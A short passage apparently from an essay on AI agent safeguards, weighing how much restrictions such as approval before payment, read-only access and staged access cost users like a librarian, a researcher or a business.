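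This argument is strong against long lists of forbidden sites and constant requests for approval, but much weaker against the other safeguards. The librarian loses almost nothing if her agent can read any shop's public pages, must stop when a site refuses it access, and needs her approval only once, before paying. A researcher loses little from an agent that can read widely but not post. Restrictions take more away from agents that negotiate with suppliers or run a company's accounts, because their users mostly want them to act on other people's systems. Staged access postpones much of that benefit, but a business that skips the stages exposes other people to a risk they never agreed to.
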